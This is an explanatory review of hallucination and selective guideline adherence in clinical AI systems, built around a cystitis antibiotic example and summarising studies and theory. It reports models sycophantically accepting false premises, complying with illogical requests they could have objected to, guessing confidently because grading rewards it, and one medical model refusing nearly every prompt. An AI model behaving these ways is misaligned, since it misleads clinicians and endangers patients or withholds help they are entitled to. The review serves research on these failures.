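# Hallucination and selective guideline adherence in clinical AI systems

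## What the systems do and what the two failures are

A clinical AI system is software that uses a machine-learning model to write, summarise or advise in patient care. Most systems now entering clinics and hospitals use a large language model (LLM), which is trained to predict text and turns a prompt into an answer, a summary or a note.

Two kinds of failure affect whether a clinician can act on such text. A system can state something that has no basis in the patient's record or in medicine, which researchers call hallucination. It can also follow part of the professional guidance that applies to a patient and leave out the rest without indicating it, which is selective guideline adherence. Either can lead to the same wrong prescription. A clinician catches a hallucination by checking the record or the literature, but catches an omission only by knowing or looking up the whole recommendation.

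### Four kinds of system

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Software transcribes the speech, and an LLM then receives the transcript with a prompt that sets out the note's template and style. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who all worked for the scribe maker Tortus at the time, print several of the prompts they used with GPT-4 in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. One prompt requires the four usual parts of a note (what the patient reports, what the clinician finds, the assessment and the plan) and forbids anything that is not in the transcript. The clinician is then supposed to check the draft.

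A record summariser works from the patient's chart instead of the conversation. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, which loads a patient's record, often several years of it, into the model's context window, the text a model can take in at once. The user picks the data sources and the time range and types a question. If the record is too long, the software splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. MedAgentBrief, another Stanford tool, drafts discharge summaries without needing a question. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), it emailed the 11 physicians of a 24-bed unit a draft for each of their patients every morning, with a line on why the patient came in, an overview of the stay and a structured summary for each diagnosis.

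Clinical decision support gives advice about a particular patient's diagnosis, tests or treatment. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, tested seven LLMs on 80 complicated cases from a cardiothoracic department and asked them for the kind of decision the hospital otherwise leaves to a meeting of about seven specialists.

A reference chatbot such as OpenEvidence takes a clinician's question, which may or may not describe a patient, and returns an answer with citations. Many such tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software first looks up documents and gives them to the model, so the answer need not rely only on what the model learned in training. The treatment-planning part of AMIE, a Google research system, searches only clinical guidelines and cites what it finds, according to *Position* (2026), a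 paper on medical AI's neglect of real treatment outcomes.

The boundaries are loose, since ChatEHR also runs fixed tasks, such as screening patients for transfer, that sit somewhere between summary and advice. It is more useful to distinguish the outputs by what they have to agree with. A scribe's note has to agree with the conversation, a summary has to agree with the record, and a reference chatbot's general answer has to agree with medical knowledge. Advice on a patient has to agree with both the record and medical knowledge, so it can conflict with either.

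### How a guideline recommendation is built

For many treatment questions, the professional standard is a clinical practice guideline, a set of recommendations that an expert body bases on a review of the evidence. Guidelines typically take years to write and can run to hundreds of pages, as *Position* notes, and their makers rarely update them. To test LLMs, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) split 3,418 guidelines into 32,155 recommendations in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They recorded the context in which each recommendation applies, the recommended action, its goal, its strength and the level of evidence behind it. They did not include a separate field for exceptions, which can matter as much as the other details. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for checking other models' medical answers,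 treats a rule's scope, triggering conditions and exceptions as things to examine before applying it.

Cystitis, a bladder infection, is a short example that has all these parts. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, lists two first-choice antibiotics for women aged 16 or over who are not pregnant. One is nitrofurantoin, 100 mg modified-release twice a day for three days, if the woman's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function calculated from a blood test, is 45 ml/minute or more. Nitrofurantoin has to pass through the kidneys into the urine to work. The other is trimethoprim, if the risk of resistance is low. If the first choices are unsuitable, the alternatives NICE lists are pivmecillinam, which is a penicillin, and a single dose of fosfomycin.

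The kidney threshold has an exception. A prescriber may use nitrofurantoin with caution at an eGFR of 30 to 44 to treat suspected or proven infection with multidrug-resistant bacteria, but only if the potential benefit outweighs the risk. So the action (this drug, at this dose, for three days) depends on several conditions, one of which can be relaxed in a defined situation.

NICE's *UTI (lower)* (2019), a visual summary of the guideline, explains that the verb in a recommendation shows how certain the benefit is, with "offer" indicating more certainty than "consider". A doctor should offer a pregnant woman an immediate antibiotic. For a woman who is not pregnant, the doctor should consider either an immediate prescription or a back-up one, which she uses if her symptoms worsen or have not started to improve within 48 hours.

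A hypothetical 71-year-old woman has had burning and frequent urination for two days, without fever. Her eGFR last week was 38, and she finished a course of trimethoprim six weeks ago. Nitrofurantoin is unsuitable because her eGFR is below 45 and nothing suggests the multidrug-resistant bacteria that would allow an exception. Trimethoprim is doubtful because NICE associates recent use with a higher risk of resistance. That leaves pivmecillinam or fosfomycin, once the prescriber has checked that her kidney function allows it.

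### Hallucination, inaccuracy and omission

In medicine, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, as *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models* (Roustan and Bastardot, 2025) notes. When applied to LLMs, the word means false or fabricated information or, more precisely, output stated as fact that neither the source given to the system nor established medical knowledge supports.

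What counts as support for a statement depends on what the statement is about. A textbook can support the claim that nitrofurantoin needs working kidneys, but only the record can support the claim that the doctor told this woman to come back if she got worse, even if the advice is sound. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the notes of 100 emergency visits. Seven times, their reviewers marked return precautions, the standard advice on when to come back, as hallucinated because the note contained none. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines a hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails. By that definition, a summary can still infer "reduced kidney function" from an eGFR of 38 without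 hallucinating.

A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something. A scribe might write "no loin tenderness" for the woman with cystitis although nobody examined her, and the invented finding would count against a kidney infection. A reference chatbot might cite a nonexistent NICE guideline on cystitis in chronic kidney disease and attribute to it a reduced dose of nitrofurantoin for her level of kidney function.

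An inaccuracy contradicts the source, as when her eGFR of 38 appears in the summary as 83. This error is hard to classify by its consequences, because nitrofurantoin would be a correct first choice at an eGFR of 83. The system has applied the guideline correctly to a number it misread, so a clinician who checks only the guideline will find nothing wrong. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* gives a similar example, in which an answer reported a lactate dehydrogenase result of 204.50 U/L as the patient's creatine kinase. The true value, 39.00 U/L, was in the same laboratory report.

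An omission leaves out relevant information that is in the source or needed for the decision. If a summary leaves out the trimethoprim course from six weeks ago, trimethoprim will look like a reasonable choice even if every sentence in the summary is true. In the MedAgentBrief pilot, a summary correctly recorded that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the oral drug was preventive, given because of an unrelated condition. Stanford reports that one physician rated the summary as likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers found that it posed no risk.

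### Where researchers draw the lines

Shah and colleagues at Stanford split each ChatEHR summary into single claims and compare each one with the record. They call a claim a hallucination if the record does not support it and an inaccuracy if the record contradicts it, as when a summary gives a laboratory value of 5.0 and the record has 3.5. They estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. To make the same distinction, Williams and colleagues call an error a hallucination only if the correct value appears nowhere in the source note. They also count omissions, which Shah and colleagues do not.

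*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) distinguished facts the source does not support, facts the source contradicts, and facts that conflict with general medical knowledge. Later authors have often merged these categories. Asgari and colleagues count contradictions as hallucinations. They divide hallucinations in notes into four types, which are fabrication, negation (denying a relevant fact), causality (guessing at a cause that nobody gave) and contextual error (mixing unrelated topics), and they put omissions in a separate category. Of the 191 hallucinated sentences they found, 56 were negations, which the Stanford definitions would class as inaccuracies. Reclassifying them would cut the hallucination count by 29%.

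*Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) counts missing key details as hallucinations too, and calls them "faithfulness hallucinations". *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* uses the term more broadly, for any output that violates the source or the instructions.

Some definitions of hallucination also cover clinical judgement. Huang and colleagues include recommendations and rationales that are inconsistent with current guidelines, which makes selective adherence a subtype of hallucination. Kim, Jeong and colleagues, in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, include any misleading medical content that a model generates, and their five groups cover errors such as fabricated guidelines, outdated references and incomplete chains of reasoning. *Addressing benchmarking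 gaps in large language models for health and medicine* has seven categories, including unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions.

The table applies five of these definitions to errors about the woman with cystitis.

| Definition | eGFR of 38 given as 83 | Invented examination finding | Trimethoprim course left out | Nitrofurantoin advised despite an eGFR of 38 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
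| Shah and colleagues | Inaccuracy | Hallucination | Not counted | Not counted |
| Williams and colleagues | Inaccuracy | Hallucination | Omission | Not counted |
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination | Omission | Not counted |
| *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination | Not counted |
| Huang and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination | Not counted | Hallucination |

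In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, instead define a hallucination as a plausible error, which may be impactful or benign. If a patient's eGFR is 38, a reported value of 380 would not qualify, because any doctor would see that it is impossible. A value of 83 would qualify, and it is impactful because it crosses the threshold for nitrofurantoin. A value of 36 is plausible and benign, at least for this decision, though the scientists warn that a benign error can become impactful when someone later relies on it. Whether an error counts as a hallucination also depends on the reader, because what fools a patient may not fool a specialist. This makes the category hard to measure, but it picks out the errors most likely to get past a check.

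*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviewed 21 sources and found no consensus on the term "hallucination" or on how to measure it, which makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common the problem is. A "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the table's columns it includes.

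### Selective guideline adherence

Selective guideline adherence means following some of the recommendations that apply to a patient, or some of the conditions of one recommendation, and dropping others without saying so. The phrase has no settled technical use, and studies of LLMs tend to report plain "adherence" as a percentage. In public administration, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) used "selective adherence" to describe officials following an algorithm's advice when it matches their stereotypes about the person concerned. The clinical usage reverses the roles, with an AI system selectively following advice written by human experts.

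Systems can have the same adherence percentage for different reasons. Suppose a system recommends ciprofloxacin for the woman with cystitis, though the drug is not in NICE's table for her. The model may lack the recommendation, in which case its adherence isn't strictly selective. Or it may reproduce the table correctly on request but still not use it for this patient. The output is the same in both cases, and the only way to tell them apart is to ask the model for the rule directly.

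Tan and colleagues tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. They measured whether each model recognises a recommendation already applied in a conversation and, separately, whether it acts on the recommendation when it has to complete the conversation itself. GPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B each recognised about 79% of the recommendations, but GPT-5 acted on 63% and Llama 3 8B on 22%. Having the recommendation in the model is therefore not enough to make the model act on it, although recognition is easier than recall, so missing knowledge may still explain part of the gap.

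A dropped condition is harder to spot. The system recommends nitrofurantoin, 100 mg modified-release twice a day for three days, in line with NICE. The guideline is real and the drug, dose and duration are right, but the system has left out the kidney function threshold. A clinician who follows the citation and skims the page will find the drug at the top of the list. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* describes a case of the same type, in which an answer cited a US recommendation on statins for a patient whose LDL cholesterol was 195 mg/dL, though that recommendation excludes people above 190. A statin may well have been the right drug for the patient, but the answer gave the wrong basis for it.

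Systems can drop a recommendation's strength and timing in the same way. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports tests that gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the full guideline for each of 3,200 scenarios, so a missing rule could not explain any failures. Still, 7.6% of the evaluations found non-adherence, though it was seldom major. Some plans left out a required first-line drug. Others made an immediately required action conditional, for instance on symptoms that "persist or worsen". The equivalent in cystitis would be an output that suggests referring a woman with signs of sepsis if she has not improved in two days, when NICE wants her in hospital.

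Guidelines can also conflict. For example, a local prescribing guideline might permit nitrofurantoin at an eGFR of 30 to 44 whenever no other drug is suitable, without mentioning resistant bacteria. A system that follows the local guideline would break NICE's rule, while one that follows NICE would withhold a drug that the local guideline allows. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but the system fails if it doesn't mention the conflict, because a reader who sees only one guideline cited can't tell that another differs. Tan and colleagues' benchmark is not designed to catch this failure, since it has one conversation for each recommendation and scores each conversation separately.

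A justified deviation is a departure from a guideline that the output discloses and supports with a patient-specific reason. In a second version of the case, the woman has also had anaphylaxis from pivmecillinam and a severe reaction to fosfomycin, and her urine culture shows resistance only to trimethoprim. The system now recommends nitrofurantoin at an eGFR of 38. It states that NICE sets a threshold of 45 and that the exception for multidrug-resistant bacteria does not cover her, explains why each listed alternative is unsuitable, and advises that a doctor review her after 48 hours. This gives a prescriber the information needed to assess the recommendation and, if necessary, disagree with it.

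The prescription is identical, including the dose, to the one in the output that omitted the threshold. If the culture had grown multidrug-resistant bacteria, the prescription might not have deviated from the guideline, because NICE's exception could have applied. Someone who scores only the drug name cannot tell these cases apart.

Full adherence to guidelines is not the goal either. NICE describes its recommendations as representing its view, under the heading "Your responsibility". *Position* describes a case in which OpenEvidence gave an explicitly guideline-directed answer that increased the patient's dose of furosemide, a diuretic. The paper argues that the dose should have been reduced, because the answer missed a prescribing cascade, in which one drug is used to treat the side effects of another. A better answer would have departed from the guideline and explained why.

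The system's reason for deviating from the guideline has to be true. If the woman's record shows no reaction to fosfomycin, the system has fabricated that reason, and the clinician will find out only by opening the allergy list.

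## Why models invent facts and drop parts of guidance

Developers train an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces hallucinations and that the usual way of grading models keeps post-training from removing them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version of the argument as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The theory covers false statements in general, so it explains invented facts much better than it explains dropped guideline conditions.

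### From predicting text to inventing facts

A model that predicts obituaries well continues the words "She was born on" with a date. If its training text never gave this woman's date of birth, the model still spreads its probability over possible dates, nearly all of them wrong. It would make fewer errors by continuing with "I don't know", but obituaries rarely say that, so it would predict them less well.

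Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a proof by comparing two tasks, generating text and judging it. They take a set of plausible texts, some valid and some erroneous, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Then they set up a quiz in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model "judges" an item valid if it gives the item a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that:

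generation error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of erroneous texts) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the probability that the model puts on texts above the threshold and the probability that the training distribution puts on them. Both subtracted terms tend to be small. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for one right date. The standard training objective pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict better just by rescaling its probabilities. So a model that gets 10% of the quiz wrong will get roughly 20% or more of its generated statements wrong.

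A model's error rate depends on whether the facts follow a pattern it can learn. Spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so the model must have seen the particular date. For arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Models seldom get capital cities wrong, because the training text repeats them. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many items in a sample occur only once, many others are probably missing from it.

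The standard adult dose of nitrofurantoin is like a widely repeated fact, such as the name of a capital city, while a dose that appears in a single case report is like a rarely recorded one, such as a person's birthday. This comparison is an extrapolation, since the theorem concerns idealised facts and not medical ones.

Rarity also doesn't explain some familiar hallucinations. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though writers usually cite a journal article many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Rarity doesn't explain errors in a patient's eGFR, the measure of kidney function in the cystitis example, because the value isn't in the training text. The model has to take it from the record, and having the record in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct reading. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two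 or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process text in chunks of several characters, which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got the answer right by spelling the word out first. A similar problem might cause a model to change an eGFR of 38 to 83, but this is a guess.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

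They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of an antibiotic in a patient with poor kidney function, and the model has a candidate dose that is 60% likely to be right. Under ordinary grading it expects 0.6 points for answering and 0 for abstaining, so it answers. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The expected score for answering is now 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model does better to abstain. At 75% confidence the two options are equal, and at 90% answering is worth 0.6 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the break-even point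 at two thirds. The 2026 version has 3.)

The scheme treats all errors alike, so a slightly low dose gets the same penalty as a toxic one. Kalai and colleagues concede this, but say that matching penalties to real harm would be impractical because harm depends on the application and the user. Also, if the grader checks only the drug and dose, a clinical answer that omits the kidney threshold gets full marks at any value of t.

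Experiments support some of this. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this safeguard raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error lost one point, but it cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

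When the questions stated an error penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The dosing example also uses a penalty of 3, so by that standard the models were too confident even after being told the rules. Because the experiment used finished models, it cannot show how much benchmark scoring shaped them during training, and that part of the explanation still rests on an argument about incentives.

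### Causes that come with clinical use

Unlike a bare factual question, a doctor's prompt may contain a false premise. A doctor might ask how long to continue nitrofurantoin in the woman with cystitis "since her kidneys are fine", when her eGFR is 38. Most text that follows such a question accepts the premise, so a model trained to predict text will tend to accept it too. Post-training can make this worse. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, it induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. In experiments, models have accepted falsehoods planted in clinical cases, but researchers can't tell from acceptance alone which of the two mechanisms caused it.

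Ambiguous abbreviations can also lead models to guess. "MS" in a note can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One possible answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain, but each chatbot gave a different wrong expansion, such as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and none asked for context. Applying this result from one obscure acronym to clinical abbreviations is an extrapolation. Their theory doesn't cover the clinical case, because its formal definition of an error excludes cases where the right answer depends on something outside the prompt.

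When information is missing, a model may fill the gap with whatever usually appears there. A scribe's template has a space for examination findings, and most notes that mention a cough also describe the chest, so "chest clear" is a likely continuation even if the doctor never listened to the chest. The return precautions that GPT-4 added to emergency summaries fit this explanation, since most such notes contain them. Kim and colleagues describe a related tendency to propose diagnoses that are over-represented in the training data. Both are plausible interpretations of observed errors, but neither comes from an experiment that varied how typical the missing detail was.

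The best evidence on long inputs comes from conversations. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a test from 950 opening questions in four fields, including medical guidelines, and continued each over several turns. They report that hallucination gets worse as the dialogue grows and that early errors lead to later ones. A model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, so later answers can build on a fact it invented earlier. These results may not carry over to patient charts, which contain other people's notes, often repetitive and sometimes contradictory.

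Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, studied how the wording of prompts relates to both failures. They gave Llama 3.3 a set of 2,075 artificial mental-health questions, and annotators found hallucinations in 6.5% of the answers and omissions in 13.2%. Questions about crisis and suicidality had omissions in 36.2% of answers but hallucinations in only 4.3%, while questions about medication had the highest hallucination rate, at 10.9%. The researchers then matched failures with successes that were similar in the user's background, topic and tone. Prompts that led to hallucinations were harder to read and longer, at about 22 words compared with 17. Prompts that led to omissions were also longer and harder to read, and they had more ambiguous pronouns.

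Matching can't rule out some other difference between the prompts, so these are only associations. The results also provide no evidence about a chart covering ten years, because the prompts were only about 20 words long.

Superseded guidelines cause a different problem, because the model may have learned its source correctly. If NICE changed the kidney threshold for nitrofurantoin tomorrow, every older page would still give 45. A model whose training text ended before the change could not have learned the new figure, and a later model's training text might still contain the old figure far more often. Outdated training text is well documented, and Kim and colleagues list obsolete guidelines among the sources of medical hallucination. The claim that older copies outweigh newer ones is an inference from how prediction works. If it is right, a confidence target won't help much, because the model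 would give the outdated figure with high confidence.

### Why a model can know a rule and apply half of it

A model sometimes applies only part of a recommendation it has learned. The simplest explanation is that exceptions appear in text less often than rules. Many pages name nitrofurantoin as a first choice for cystitis. Fewer mention the kidney-function threshold, and fewer still mention the exception for multidrug-resistant bacteria. A system that recommends the drug without the threshold is reproducing the most common form of the advice.

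The proof about generating and judging text does not apply here, since the shortened recommendation can consist entirely of true sentences. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists a similar cause, "knowledge overshadowing", in which common knowledge crowds out rarer knowledge. It is still conjecture that this happens with clinical exceptions. Testing it would require comparing recommendations whose exceptions are equally hard to apply but appear in training text at different frequencies.

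The model may also have trouble finding the fact that triggers the exception. A doctor might mention the eGFR in the first message and ask for a prescription twenty messages later. Kim and colleagues say that models rely too heavily on the start of a prompt, which would make them more likely to use a fact given early than one given late, but they present this as a parallel with human anchoring, not as a measured effect. *HALLUHARD* is about ungrounded claims, so it doesn't show whether models forget conditions as a conversation grows.

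When nobody has mentioned the patient's eGFR, the system should ask for it. But Kalai and colleagues point out that binary grading gives no credit for requesting clarification, so a model that asks about kidney function before recommending a drug scores the same as one that gets the answer wrong. This probably discourages questions, although their experiment measured only abstention.

Conflicts between national guidelines produce a different kind of partial adherence. Suppose one country recommends three days of one antibiotic and another recommends five days of a different one. The training text contains both recommendations, often without saying which country each comes from, and the doctor's prompt seldom names the country. The model might then combine the drug from one guideline with the duration from the other, which would match neither. Mixed training text is a plausible cause, but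 this is a hypothesis, and a model could give the same answer through ordinary error.

A user's stated preference can also bias the answer. If a doctor writes, "I'd like to use trimethoprim," for the woman who finished a course six weeks ago, a sycophantic model agrees and leaves out the warning about recent use. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experimental evidence from outside medicine. In some studies, the human ratings used to train models sometimes favoured agreeable or convincingly written answers over true ones. In another, many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. The same pressure probably makes models drop guideline conditions, but those studies did not measure that.

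### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Several papers claim to prove that no LLM can ever be free of hallucination. The best known is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a model as a computable function from questions to answers and say that it hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one question wrong. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from set theory:

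1. Number all the models in a list, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number all possible questions.
2. Define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on.
3. Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong.

A small change to the proof shows that every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates this result and adds that using a second LLM to check the first cannot eliminate the problem, because the theorem also applies to the checker.

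The proof is valid, but it defines the "correct answers" as whatever contradicts the models. It shows that for any model there is some possible set of truths that the model would get wrong, which does not mean that a model must be wrong about nitrofurantoin. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, so the limit applies there too. If so, it would apply to general problem solvers that have to handle every computable question, but a prescriber needs answers to far fewer.

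A model can make infinitely many errors and still make them very rarely. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result but prove that the probability of hallucination can be brought as close to zero as one likes. For example, all the failures could be on questions so long that nobody types them. The proof requires enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. It does not account for changes over time in what counts as an acceptable answer, so it gives no assurance about superseded guidelines.

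Kalai and Vempala proved earlier that hallucination is, in a statistical sense, inevitable for calibrated models. *Innovation* (2026) explains that their theorem covers models that generate text without a prompt and defines a fact as anything the training distribution can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one about this morning's blood test.

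The later work with Nachum and Zhang adds prompts and abstention to the analysis and limits the claim to base models, which have only been through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that hallucination is not inevitable for every model, using the example of a program that answers questions with a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it is a badly calibrated predictor of text, as their inequality requires.

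The strongest form of the claim therefore does not hold for models that can abstain. Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) says that abstaining can also avoid many supposedly inevitable errors. However, abstaining leaves questions unanswered. Imamura proves that for some families of yes-or-no questions, no computable system can avoid all errors and still answer every question in a certain required set, even if it may abstain on the others. This is a worst-case result about undecidable domains and gives no error rate. A fixed table of drugs, doses and kidney thresholds is finite, so a program can in principle answer every question about what the table contains.

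A clinical system that lists only its highest-confidence diagnoses will invent fewer diagnoses but miss more correct ones. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) studies a loosely analogous trade-off in a formal setting, where an algorithm ensures that its output is eventually valid by drawing on a narrower and narrower part of the language.

The theorem of Xu and colleagues assumes that a model learns the truth only from examples of questions and answers, and they say it does not apply to a model that can consult an external source. Retrieval can supply a rare exception or last month's guideline without the model having to remember it. But Kalai and colleagues caution that when a search finds nothing conclusive, binary grading still rewards a guess. The model must also apply what it retrieves, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not always do so even when given the full guideline.

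## Laboratory tests of fabrication

In several laboratory tests of fabrication, researchers write a patient case that includes a made-up blood test or disease, then check whether the model questions it or explains it. An invented test measures nothing, so any interpretation of its result is a fabrication, and researchers can identify it without a panel of specialists.

### One invented detail in each case

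Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, gave six LLMs 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had validated. Each case contained one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. For the woman with cystitis, this might be a raised "urinary calvorin". The cases came in short and long versions with the same medical content. The researchers ran every model with its standard settings, with a warning added to the prompt, and with the temperature at zero, which gave 5,400 outputs. They counted an output as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the made-up detail.

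On average, the models hallucinated in 66% of cases, and in 44% with the warning. Rates for individual models ranged from 50% to 82%. That range must exclude the runs with the warning, because the warning lowered the rate for the best model, GPT-4o, from 53% to 23%. Short cases produced slightly more hallucinations than long ones.

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Setting it to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely word every time, brought no significant improvement. That makes sense if the most likely continuation accepts the invented test.

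Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran the same kind of test on GPT-5. It adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%, far below the 23% that GPT-4o reached with a warning. GPT-5 may usually have been able to tell that the detail was invented but said so only when warned. This would be consistent with Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, which reports that models complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to object. Alternatively, the warning may have made GPT-5 doubt every detail, whether real or invented.

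### A one-line warning as a remedy

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the warning as a single line reminding the model that the information it had received might be inaccurate. A hospital or software company could add such a line to every prompt without retraining the model.

Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, describes a later Mount Sinai-led experiment with 20 models. Brief safety reminders cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The experiment counted harmful choices, not fabrications, in response to prepared clinical instructions, so its rates are not comparable with the earlier ones. However, the reminders removed about two fifths of the failures, which is similar to the third removed by the warning in the six-model test.

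The planted-detail test can't measure how often the warning makes a model challenge real findings. Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that challenged every finding would get a perfect score. In a clinic almost all findings are real, and a doctor who keeps seeing them challenged may stop reading the challenges. A fairer test would include real but rare signs and count how often the warned model rejected them.

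### False advice in real discharge notes

After testing models with invented terms, the Mount Sinai group tested them with bad advice. Omar, Sorin, Wieler and colleagues published *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports nine leading models and more than a million prompts.

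Two physicians took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. One was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk, and another was to avoid citrus before laboratory tests. The researchers also used 140 health myths that physicians picked from more than 760 forum posts, and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote.

The models accepted about 32% of the falsehoods even though the basic prompt asked them to identify incorrect or fabricated information. In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports rates of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the Reddit myths.

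The researchers also tested each falsehood with ten kinds of bad argument. Models accepted more falsehoods when told that a senior clinician had confirmed the statement, but acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when they were told that many people supported it.

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, told the press that the wording of a claim affects these models more than its correctness. The experiment with arguments supports this, because it changed the wording and kept the claim. The gap between discharge notes and Reddit is weaker evidence, since the two sets contained different claims. Some of the Reddit posts recommended rectal garlic, which is easier to recognise as nonsense than advice about citrus. Clinical language can't fully explain the gap, because the models seldom accepted the falsehoods in the physicians' scenarios. Length may account for part of the difference, since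 a discharge note is long and has one false line among many true ones.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the falsehoods, while Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) puts the worst model's rate at 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. According to a *Lancet* commentary carried in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, models tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no falsehoods, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

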